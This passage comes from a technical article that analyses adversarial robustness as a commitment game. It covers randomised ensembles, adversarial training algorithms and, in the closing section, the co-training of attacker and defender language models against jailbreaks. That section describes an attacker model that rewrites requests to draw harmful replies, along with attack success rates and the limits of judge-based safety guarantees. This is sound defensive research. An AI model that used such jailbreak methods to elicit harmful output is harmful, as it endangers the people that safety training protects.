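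The penalty creates a gap of 0.05 between the two orders, and mixing removes it. For small penalties the gap is half the penalty rate, so it disappears as the penalty approaches zero. The example also illustrates a consequence that Pinot and colleagues draw from their theorem, that an attack which works on all classifiers is never the best attack on any of them. Gathering the inputs at 0 forces an error rate of 0.5 on every classifier, but it gains nothing against the constant classifier, and a stronger attack would do better against the accurate one.

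Both results are correct, and Pydi and Jog attribute the difference to the penalty. Which result applies depends on the attacker. Someone with unlimited time and no fear of discovery resembles the attacker without a penalty, and someone who pays for each attempt resembles the attacker with one.

### What a mixture gains over its members

In practice a defender can't choose from all possible classifiers. It has a few trained networks, or the networks of one particular design, and mixing may then help even against an attacker with no costs. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for how much. For a given input, take the probability that the defender draws a classifier which the attacker could fool if it knew the draw. Then subtract the largest probability of success that the attacker can get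 from one alteration without knowing the draw. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the coin game, and prove that:

adversarial risk of the mixture = average adversarial risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

On the line, both classifiers in the mixture have a risk of 1. At 0, the attacker could fool either classifier if it knew which one was drawn, but a single move fools only one of them, so the matching penny gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. At −1 and 1, moving the input to 0 fools both classifiers, so the gap is zero. Half of the inputs are at 0, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before.

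The formula shows that a mixture is never worse than the average of its members, but it can be worse than the best of them. It beats the best member only if the average matching penny gap exceeds the difference between the average member and the best one. If all the classifiers have parallel boundaries, for instance, an alteration that fools a classifier with a wider margin also fools the others that are vulnerable at that input, so the gap is zero and mixing doesn't help.

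At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single input surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers, each with a straight boundary exactly ε away in a different direction. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the input in the right direction, so each has a risk of 1, but no move fools two of them. A mixture spread over all directions therefore has a risk of 0. Here too, a constant classifier would do just as well.

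For two classifiers the condition is especially simple. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. If this share is larger than the difference between the two adversarial risks, the best mixture is a fair coin toss, with a risk of:

(risk of the first + risk of the second − that share) / 2.

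Otherwise the defender can do no better than use the more robust classifier alone. Uneven odds never beat both an even mixture and the more robust classifier alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag also show that the risk of a mixture of two is at least the smaller of the stronger member's risk and half the weaker member's. With more members, ordered from most to least robust, the mixture's risk is at least the smallest of the first member's risk, half the second's, a third of the third's, and so on. A mixture of many weak classifiers can in principle be strong, but only if they fail in very different ways.

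### Replacing the coin with a better classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a second example in which the restriction to simple classifiers matters. Half of the data sit at one point with label 1, and the other half are divided equally among three points with label 0. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3. Two linear classifiers reach 1/3, and choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives a risk of 1/4. By the formula, the improvement of 1/12 comes from one of the three smaller points, which holds 1/6 of the data and has a matching penny gap of 1/2.

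Their main theorem shows that the defender could have done without the coin here too. When there are only two labels, for every mixture there is a single classifier that is at least as robust. To find it, let h(x) be the probability that the mixture outputs label 1 on input x. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classifier that outputs label 1 whenever h(x) is above α. The proof compares these threshold classifiers with the mixture:

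1. Take an input with true label 0. The attacker wants to make h(x′) as large as possible. Suppose it can reach 0.7. The mixture's loss on this input is then 0.7.
2. The same alteration fools every threshold classifier with α below 0.7, and no alteration fools the ones with α above 0.7. If α is uniformly random, the average loss of the threshold classifiers on this input is therefore also 0.7.
3. The same reasoning works for inputs with true label 1, where the attacker wants to make h(x′) as small as possible.
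4. Averaged over all thresholds, the risk of the threshold classifiers equals the risk of the mixture. The best threshold is at least as good as the average one.

The equality in the last step holds if h is continuous or takes only finitely many values. Otherwise, the average risk of the threshold classifiers can be lower but not higher.

For a fair coin toss between two classifiers, only two threshold rules matter. One outputs label 1 if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. In the four-point example, the risks of these rules average 1/4, so at least one rule has a risk of 1/4 or less. That rule is no longer linear, since no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. In the example on the line, the "either" rule has a risk of 1. The "both" rule never outputs plus, because the two classifiers never output it together, so it is a constant classifier with a risk of 1/2. The two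 risks average 3/4, which is the risk of the mixture.

The theorem explains why Pydi and Jog find no benefit from mixing. Their set of classifiers already contains every threshold rule that a mixture could produce. A smaller set would also work, as long as it contains the "either" rule and the "both" rule for any two of its classifiers. A set of linear classifiers usually doesn't meet this condition, and the set of networks with a fixed design may not either.

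The penalty of Pinot and colleagues changes the answer because the second step assumes that the attacker makes the same move whichever threshold it faces. An attacker penalized for each move will move an input only if the defender's classifier would otherwise label it correctly, so its moves depend on the threshold.

### More than two labels

A threshold turns one number into a choice between two labels, but it gives no rule for choosing among three or more, and the theorem fails in that case. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for a finite set of data points. It calls two points "in conflict" if they have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other, so that the attacker can move both to the same place.

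The paper's simplest example has five equally common points arranged in a ring, each with its own label. The attacker can move each point anywhere within an area that overlaps only the areas of its two neighbours. A single classifier protects a point if it outputs the right label throughout that point's area. It can't protect two neighbours, because it can output only one label where their areas overlap. Any three of the five points include at least two neighbours, so the best single classifier protects only two points and has an adversarial risk of 3/5.

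A randomised classifier can do better by outputting each of the two labels in an overlap with probability 1/2. The attacker then succeeds half the time on every point, so the risk is 1/2. An attacker who commits first can force the same loss by sending half of each point's inputs to the overlap on its left and half to the overlap on its right. Each overlap then contains two labels in equal numbers, so any classifier gets half of them wrong. The order of commitment therefore changes the risk by 1/10 here if the defender can't randomise, even though it can choose any deterministic classifier.

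The difference can be much larger. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend a three-label example from earlier work to K points, each with a different label, placed so that an attacker can move any two to the same place but never three. A single classifier can protect only one point, so its risk is 1 − 1/K, while randomising keeps the risk at 1/2. The difference is 1/6 with three labels and 0.4 with ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of labels grows.

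They also show that a difference is possible only if the points form at least one of three patterns. The first is a group of points that all conflict with each other but can't all reach a common place. The second is a ring of conflicts like the one above, with an odd number of points and at least five. The third is such a ring with conflicts and non-conflicts swapped. None of these can occur with only two labels. For example, the labels around a ring of conflicts would have to alternate, so the ring would have an even number of points. The first pattern is also impossible if the budget limits the change to each pixel separately, as it often does for images. One of these patterns isn't enough to guarantee a benefit, which also depends on how common each point is. Deciding whether the benefit reaches a given size is computationally hard in general.

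The worked examples compare as follows. In the last column, the attacker may randomise.

| Game | Best single classifier commits first | Best mixture commits first | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, two given classifiers | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Line, all classifiers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Line, all classifiers, attacks have a cost | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four points, linear classifiers | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
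| Ring of five labels, all classifiers | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If no two points are in conflict, an ideal classifier has zero adversarial risk and the order doesn't matter. Any benefit from mixing must then come from the limits of the classifiers the defender can train.

### Randomised ensembles in practice

A randomised ensemble is a small set of trained networks from which the defender draws one at random for each input. Pinot and colleagues built one from two networks. They trained the first by ordinary adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples made for the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they reported an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone.

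The improvement disappeared under a stronger attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the original evaluation used an attack unsuited to ensembles. That attack searched for alterations that raised the average loss of the two networks, which can produce an alteration that fools neither network even when another would fool one. Under an attack designed for randomised ensembles, the ensembles were less robust than the single adversarially trained network they contained, across several network designs and image datasets.

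Their later theory helps to explain the failure. Because the attacker could fool the second network on practically every image, mixing could help only if the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network separately, but not both with the same alteration, was larger than the first network's accuracy under attack. This is hard to achieve, because alterations that fool one network often fool another. The earlier tests had also favoured drawing the first network about 90% of the time, which was a warning sign because such uneven odds are never the only optimum for two classifiers.

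Randomised ensembles can work if the training takes the theory into account. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) train each new network against attacks on the whole current mixture, so that it stays reasonably robust but fails on different inputs from the others. On CIFAR-10, their ensembles of four or five networks were about three to five percentage points more accurate under the stronger attack than a single adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues had reported a gain of a little over one point with a similar approach.

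These gains come more from having several networks than from choosing one at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared their randomized ensembles with deterministic ones that average the outputs of all their members, and found nearly the same robustness. This result fits the threshold theorem, although that theorem covers only two labels. A single combined classifier can often replace the random draw, but it takes more computation because the defender must run every network on each input instead of just one.

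### Hidden draws and repeated attempts

As in the coin game, mixing helps only if the draw stays hidden. If it leaks, the risk rises to the average risk of the members. By the formula of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, hiding the draw therefore lowers the risk by exactly the average matching penny gap. On the line, a leak raises the risk from 3/4 to 1. Everything else can be public. Their attacker knows the classifiers and the odds and can query the system without limit, but it can neither see nor influence the random choice behind each answer.

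A defender who draws a classifier once and keeps using it lets the attacker find out which one it is. On the line, the attacker can move a minus input to 1. If the output is still minus, the defender must be using the left classifier, and moving the input to −1 will succeed, so the attacker never needs more than two tries.

Drawing again for every query prevents this, but it lets the attacker keep repeating the same attack. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/2, this is 75% after two tries, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. Adversarial risk misses this effect because it measures the average result of a single try. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues choose it deliberately, as a measure of long-run accuracy, and note that Lucas and colleagues have studied attackers who make many attempts and need only one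 success. The average is a reasonable measure for a spam filter, where each mistake does a little harm, but a poor one for a system guarding something valuable, where an attacker may need to succeed only once to do serious damage.

Repeated attempts by the attacker can reverse the ranking of two defences. In the ring of five labels, the best single classifier protects two of the five points however often the attacker tries, so its risk stays at 3/5. The randomised classifier has a lower risk, 1/2, on the first try, but it protects no point with certainty, and a second try raises its risk to 3/4.

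## Do training algorithms respect the order they are meant to solve?

Pydi and Jog's theorems describe how well a defender who commits first could do, but not how to find a classifier that does that well. In practice, a training program alternates between updating the attack and updating the classifier, many thousands of times, and the defender commits only when training stops. Whether the final classifier suits a defender who moves first depends on the details of these updates.

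### The adversarial training loop

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out to minimise the adversarial risk of a neural network with weights θ. Instead of counting mistakes, they used a loss L called the cross-entropy, which is smooth and falls as the network gives more probability to the correct label. Their training loop became the standard one. It repeats four steps:

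1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bring back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeat. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and train. Move the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the loss on these images.
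4. Throw the altered images away and start again with a new batch.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps per batch for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

In step 2, the attacker is a true follower because it starts from scratch and responds to the current network. In step 3, however, the weights change as if the attacker had committed first and would never respond. The loop can still work because the weights change only a little before the attacker responds again.

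### Following the gradient of a maximum

The argument for step 3 uses Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions defined as a maximum. Let φ(θ) be the loss after the attacker's best response to θ. If the best response is unique and the loss is smooth enough, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of L with that attack held fixed. The best attack shifts slightly when θ changes, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because the attack is already at a maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

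The argument also fails when several attacks tie for best. Suppose a classifier has two weights, u and v, both 0. Attack A causes a loss of 1 + u + 2v and attack B a loss of 1 + u − 2v, so both cause a loss of 1. A gradient step against A with a learning rate of 0.1 changes u to −0.1 and v to −0.2. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.3, and the attacker will now use B. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but doesn't prevent it.

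*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample of this kind to the corollary of Danskin's theorem that the 2017 argument relied on. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the 2023 paper's remedy is to collect several adversarial examples and look for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example above, the average of the two gradients changes only u, and a step along it lowers both losses to 0.9.

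A bad step doesn't have to ruin the run. After the step against A, the next step, against B, returns v to 0 and moves u to −0.2, where both losses are 0.8. Jin and colleagues prove a general result of this type for smooth losses. If the attacker always gets within ε of the maximum and the weights move in small enough steps, training gets close to a stationary point of φ, where no small change of the weights gives a first-order improvement. The remaining error is proportional to ε. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and the researchers say current theory can't explain why.

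### What a leader's optimum looks like

Even with good gradients, it isn't obvious what training should converge to. Many earlier analyses looked for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player gains from a small move while the other stays put. This target ignores who commits first, as Jin and colleagues show with the loss

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y².

The defender's x and the attacker's y both lie between −1 and 1. If the defender commits to x, the attacker's best response is y = 5x/2 when that is within the limits, and the loss is 21x²/4. For x farther from 0, the attacker chooses the endpoint nearer to 5x/2, and the loss is higher. The defender therefore commits to x = 0, and the defender-first value is 0.

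If the attacker commits to y, the defender's best response is always an endpoint, because the loss curves downwards in x. The loss is then −1 − 5|y| − y², so the attacker chooses y = 0, which gives an attacker-first value of −1 and a duality gap of 1.

The origin is the defender's best choice as leader, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker stayed at y = 0, the defender could move to x = 1 and lower the loss to −1. But when the defender leads, the attacker responds to its move. If the defender moves to x = 0.1, the attacker answers with y = 0.25 and the loss rises to about 0.05.

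Jin and colleagues call a point like this a local minimax point. At such a point, the attacker can't gain by a small move, and whenever the defender moves by a distance of up to δ, the attacker can respond by moving at most h(δ) to make the loss at least as high as before. The distance h(δ) may be much larger than δ, but it must shrink to zero as δ does. In the example, h(δ) = δ is enough.

For smooth losses, second derivatives provide a test. Write f_xx, f_xy and f_yy for the second derivatives at a point where both first derivatives are zero. With one number per player, the point is a local minimax point if

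f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0.

The second expression is the curvature of the defender's loss once the attacker's response is included. At the origin it is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, so the origin is a local minimum of that loss. If the attacker's move is held fixed, the origin is instead a local maximum, because f_xx is −2. It is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium, which would need f_xx to be at least zero.

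### The speed of the follower

Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest algorithm for such problems. At each step, the defender moves down the gradient in x and the attacker moves up the gradient in y. Let γ be the attacker's learning rate divided by the defender's. For small steps, using this ratio has about the same effect as having the attacker take γ steps for each of the defender's.

In the example, this ratio decides whether the algorithm finds the leader's optimum. The stability test that Jin and colleagues use depends on the matrix

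| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in x** | 2/γ | −5/γ |
| **Change in y** | 5 | −2 |

The players settle at the origin if both eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. The determinant, 21/γ, is always positive, so they settle exactly when the sum of the diagonal, 2/γ − 2, is negative, which means γ is above 1. With equal learning rates and very small steps, the players circle the origin forever. If the defender learns faster, they spiral away from it.

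No fixed ratio γ is large enough for every loss. Jin and colleagues show that, for any fixed γ, some loss has a local minimax point where the algorithm doesn't settle. For some other loss, the algorithm settles at a point that isn't even locally optimal for either order of moves. But as γ grows without limit, the points where the algorithm settles become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature in some direction of the attack. An attacker that learns much faster than the defender has time to respond to each of the defender's small moves, so it behaves like a follower. The standard training loop takes 7 or 40 attack steps for each weight step, which also makes the attacker faster, in line with this result.

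Even a fast follower may search only near its current move. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the defender chooses x to minimize the loss 0.2xy − cos y, and the attacker chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. At x = 0, the attacks y = π and y = −π tie for best, with a loss of 1. Raising x makes the attack near π more damaging, and lowering x does the same for the attack near −π, so a defender facing a full search should choose x = 0. But an attacker that searches only around π misses the attack near −π. The defender can then reduce the loss by lowering x, so gradient descent-ascent doesn't settle at the true optimum.

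Random starting points reduce this danger. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, even though the attacks were far apart. They concede that isolated, much stronger attacks could still exist that gradient methods rarely find.

### Refitting the classifier every round

If a fast attacker helps, a defender who moves too far between attacks should cause problems. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which each player plays a full best response to the other's last move.

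The classifier is linear. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total. The defender minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for inputs classified correctly by a wide enough margin, plus a penalty on large weights. Given the label, the features are independent, and each feature's mean has the same size but opposite signs in the two classes. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε.

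Take a feature with a mean of 0.1 in the plus class and −0.1 in the minus class, and let ε be 0.3. The attacker can push the average plus input past zero to the other side. If the feature starts with a positive weight, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Weight the attacker sees | Mean in the plus class after the attack | Weight after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | Negative |
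| 2 | Negative | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | Negative |

The attack makes the feature informative again by reversing or exaggerating its relationship to the label, and the defender learns from it each time. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features like this one and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

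Yet the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. The attacker shifts the feature by only 0.1, which makes its mean zero in both classes. The defender then gives the feature zero weight because it is useless for classification. The attacker has no reason to change its plan, because altering a feature with zero weight has no effect. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any combination of feature means in their model. All equilibria share the same classifier, which ignores every feature whose mean is no larger than the budget. The game therefore has the same value whichever player commits first, and alternating best responses fail even though there is no duality gap.

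A defender who anticipates the attack avoids the cycle. Against a linear classifier, the most damaging alteration has a simple formula: shift every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Substituting this formula into the loss leaves an ordinary minimisation problem:

min over w of the average of max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + ε × the sum of |wᵢ|), plus the penalty on large weights.

This is the defender-first problem with the attacker's response written into it. A unit of weight on the weak feature raises the classifier's margin by 0.1 on average but lowers it by 0.3 after the attack, so the best weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues call this method optimal adversarial training and prove that it gives all such features zero weight.

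An experiment on artificial data compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and many others had a mean of 0.01, with an attack budget of 0.02. The classifier from alternating training got every unaltered test input right and every attacked one wrong. The classifier from optimal adversarial training got about 70% right in both cases, which is what the single reliable feature allows.

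In distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, with an attack budget of 64 on a scale of 0 to 255, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, while alternating training was at about 20%. Both methods took five gradient steps on the weights in each round. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one step, the two methods did about equally well. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20.

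The paper calls the single-step result surprising, but it fits Danskin's theorem. As long as no weight crosses zero, the formula gives the same attack for slightly different weights. The gradient with the attack held fixed then equals the gradient of the defender-first loss, so both methods take the same first step. They differ only when the defender keeps moving against an outdated attack. The standard loop for neural networks takes one weight step per attack, so it is closer to the single-step version, which worked, than to the full best responses in the theorem.

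### When the attacker maximises the wrong loss

Training algorithms also depart from the original problem by replacing the number of mistakes with the cross-entropy. Gradient methods need this replacement because the classification error is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue that the replacement is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

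The cross-entropy, measured in bits, is never lower than the classification error, so if the defender makes the cross-entropy small, the error must also be small. The attacker's goal is a large error, but increasing the cross-entropy doesn't ensure this because it is only an upper bound on the error.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two possible outputs of a classifier. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of these outputs:

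| Output | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy in bits | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.18 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 | Yes |

An attacker that maximises the cross-entropy chooses A, which leaves the classifier unsure but correct, and misses the successful attack. The defender then trains on the wrong example. This can happen even if the attacker finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy, so more attack steps wouldn't solve the problem.

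Their alternative gives the two players different objectives. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the score the network gives to a wrong class minus the score it gives to the correct one. A positive margin means a mistake, so the attacker can succeed if and only if the largest margin within the budget is positive. Unlike the error, the margin also has a useful gradient. The attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

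1. For each wrong class, search separately for the alteration that maximises the margin in favour of that class.
2. Compare the results and keep the alteration with the largest margin.
3. During training, move the weights one step to lower the cross-entropy on that altered input.

The players no longer optimise the same quantity, so the training game isn't zero-sum and weak duality doesn't apply to it. The defender still leads, and the attacker still responds to the current classifier.

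Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and tested each with five attacks. The table shows each network's lowest accuracy under any single attack, because attacks that find fewer mistakes overestimate robustness. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training, and "last" is the version at the end of training. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) is an attack that takes a single large step.

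| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA helps most at the end of training. Networks trained with PGD often show robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then declines as training continues. Accuracy hardly declined in the networks trained with BETA. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong loss causes robust overfitting. The experiment supports this, but it covers only one network design and one dataset. A developer who stops PGD training at the right moment also gets nearly the same robustness as with BETA, which needs more computation because it runs a separate search for each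 of the nine wrong classes.

BETA was also used to test nine robust networks from a public leaderboard. With 30 steps and one start, its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. An existing attack that also targets one class at a time did at least as well as BETA on every network. Targeting specific wrong classes therefore seems to matter more than the details of BETA.

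The guarantee for the margin assumes that the attacker finds its maximum. BETA gives the attacker the right objective, but like PGD it searches with gradients and can miss the best attack.

### Training against a specific attack

Maximising a nonconcave function is NP-hard in general, so a practical attacker has to approximate the maximum. If the approximation is poor, the defender may learn to defeat the search method without becoming robust. The network trained with FGSM ended with 94% accuracy against FGSM and 0% against a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2017 with large budgets. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of alterations that the network can learn to recognise them.

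A poor attack can also leave the defender with nothing to learn from, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out. Suppose the loss is θδ², where θ is positive and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1. A gradient search that starts at δ = 0 stays there, because the slope is zero. The loss is then zero whatever θ is, so the defender doesn't change θ. Against the best attacks, δ = 1 or δ = −1, the defender would learn to reduce θ.

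In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (2022), Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues therefore replace the ideal attacker with a list of specific attack algorithms. Each algorithm Aᵢ takes the defender's weights x and some random numbers z, and returns an attack. The defender solves:

min over x of the average over z of: max over i of f(x, Aᵢ(x, z)).

The maximum is now over a short list of attack algorithms, so the defender can compute it by running all of them. Each attack is a function of the weights, so the order of moves is explicit.

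This changes the gradient. When the defender changes x, the loss changes directly and also because the algorithm returns a different attack:

total gradient = gradient in x with the attack held fixed + effect of x on the attack × gradient in y.

At an exact maximum inside the attacker's limits, the gradient with respect to y is zero and the second term disappears, as in Danskin's theorem. If the attack stops early, the second term remains, but the standard training loop omits it.

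Holding the attack fixed when computing the defender's gradient can move the defender in the wrong direction. With the loss −x² + 5xy − y², if the attacker starts at y = 0 and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05, the attack is y = 0.25x. The loss is then 0.1875x², so the defender should choose x = 0. The defender moves towards 0 by descending the total gradient, 0.375x, which includes the effect of x on the attack. With the attack held fixed, the gradient is −2x + 5y = −0.75x, and descending it moves the defender away from 0. If the attacker's learning rate is 0.1, descending either gradient moves the defender towards 0, but the total gradient is five times as large.

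Fiez and colleagues prove that the defender makes almost steady progress on its objective if the attack algorithms are smooth, meaning that their output and its rate of change vary gradually with the weights. The defender then can't cycle, and it reaches an approximate stationary point in a polynomial number of steps. The proof covers gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps, including versions with momentum.

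The guarantee doesn't cover PGD, because bringing pixels back within the budget isn't a smooth operation. It also weakens as attacks get longer. For T steps of gradient ascent, the bound on how fast the attack can change with the weights is (1 + ηL)ᵀ, where η is the attack's learning rate and L limits how fast the loss gradient changes. With ηL = 0.1, the bound is about 2.6 for 10 steps and 45 for 40 steps. Fiez and colleagues didn't see this exponential growth in their experiments, and they prove that it can't occur when the loss is concave in the attack.

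Their first experiment used a toy GAN whose generator and discriminator had one parameter each. Ordinary gradient descent-ascent cycled without settling. When the discriminator restarted near zero and took 10 steps before each generator step, the generator settled at the correct value. It got there faster with the total gradient than with the gradient that treats the discriminator as fixed.

They then trained a network on MNIST against 10 steps of gradient ascent, without the projection that PGD uses. The total gradient gave higher accuracy under attack than the standard gradient, but each update took up to twice as much computation. The improvement carried over to attacks that used other settings and similar computing power. These tests were small, and Fiez and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

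A solution to the new problem is a good commitment against the listed algorithms, but not necessarily against stronger ones. In the example above, suppose the attacker's learning rate is only 0.02. Its single step gives y = 0.1x, so the loss is −0.51x². The defender's best choice is then x = 1 or x = −1, where it expects a loss of −0.51. But an attacker who searches the whole range after training ends can answer x = 1 with y = 1 and raise the loss to 3. The defender could have guaranteed a loss of 0 by choosing x = 0.

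## Does training an attacker and a language model together give a guarantee?

The defender in the last example prepared for a weak attack algorithm and lost to a stronger one. When the defender is a language model, developers can replace the fixed algorithm with a second language model that learns to write attacks. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. A separate judge model sets the rewards by classifying each reply as safe or unsafe.

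### Who leads in each set-up

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared three ways to train:

- **Frozen model, trained attacker.** The model is the leader, and the attacker learns to respond to it.
- **Fixed attacks, trained model.** The attacker is the leader, and the model learns to respond to a set of prompts that never changes.
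- **Co-training.** Neither side leads during training, because each keeps adjusting to the other's latest version. When training ends, the developer releases the model's weights, and the defender becomes the leader.

The attacker trained against a frozen model used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's attacks. This repetition fits the theory, since a follower facing a fixed defence needs only one good attack.

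The model trained on fixed prompts soon handled those prompts almost perfectly, but it did less well on new ones. Liu and colleagues tested it on the attacks in WildJailbreak, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 74% of these attacks before training, 51% after training on fixed prompts and 37% after co-training.

Self-RedTeam uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request from a dataset of half harmful and half harmless requests, and the defender replies to the rewritten prompt. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request.

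### The safe-at-equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues motivate co-training with a theorem: at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. The theorem counts reward instead of loss, so the defender maximises and the attacker minimises. An unsafe reply earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe reply earns 0 or more. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the players are at a Nash equilibrium, but the defender's reply to some prompt y is unsafe.
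2. An attacker who always sent y would hold the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least this well, or it would switch to y. The defender's average reward at the equilibrium is therefore −1.
3. A defender who refused every prompt would earn 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the players weren't at an equilibrium after all.

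The argument covers prompts that the attacker never sends at the equilibrium, because the attacker would start sending any that led to an unsafe reply.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- **A safe policy exists.** The defender must have some policy that earns at least 0 on every prompt. In the proof, this is the policy of always refusing.
- **The attacker can send any prompt.** Self-RedTeam's attacker only rewrites requests from its dataset, and it may never learn to write some of the prompts that would work.
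- **The judge is right.** If the judge accepts some harmful replies, the theorem guarantees only that it will accept the defender's replies, which may still be harmful.
- **The equilibrium is global.** Neither player can gain from any change of strategy, however large. Training can at best reach a point where small changes to the weights no longer help.

The last assumption is also hard to meet in Self-RedTeam, because two players who share their weights can't easily change strategy separately. An update that improves the attacks may also alter the defence. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

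### When the order drops out, and when it returns

Under these assumptions, the order of commitment doesn't matter. Let m(y) be the highest reward any reply to prompt y can earn, which is never negative because refusal earns 0. If the attacker commits to a prompt first, the defender gives the best reply, so the attacker chooses the prompt with the lowest m(y). If the defender commits first, it can commit to the best reply for every prompt, and the attacker again chooses the prompt with the lowest m(y). The defender's plan is a dominant strategy, like "do the opposite" in the coin game.

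This equality matters because Liu and colleagues write their objective as the minimum over attackers of the maximum over defenders, which means the attacker commits first. But a released model is fixed before its attackers choose their attacks.

The order matters again if the model can't carry out the ideal plan. Suppose there are two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and the model is too limited to tell them apart. It must refuse both or answer both. We again count losses, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0.2 for a needless refusal.

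| | Attacker sends the harmful prompt | Attacker sends the harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses both** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Model answers both** | 1 | 0 |

If the model commits first, it refuses both prompts and the loss is 0.2. If the attacker commits first, the model can choose the right rule for that prompt and the loss is 0. Secret randomisation removes this difference. The model refuses with probability 5/6, and the expected loss is 1/6 in either order. But at this equilibrium the model answers the harmful prompt one time in six. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because refusing everything no longer earns at least 0 on every prompt.

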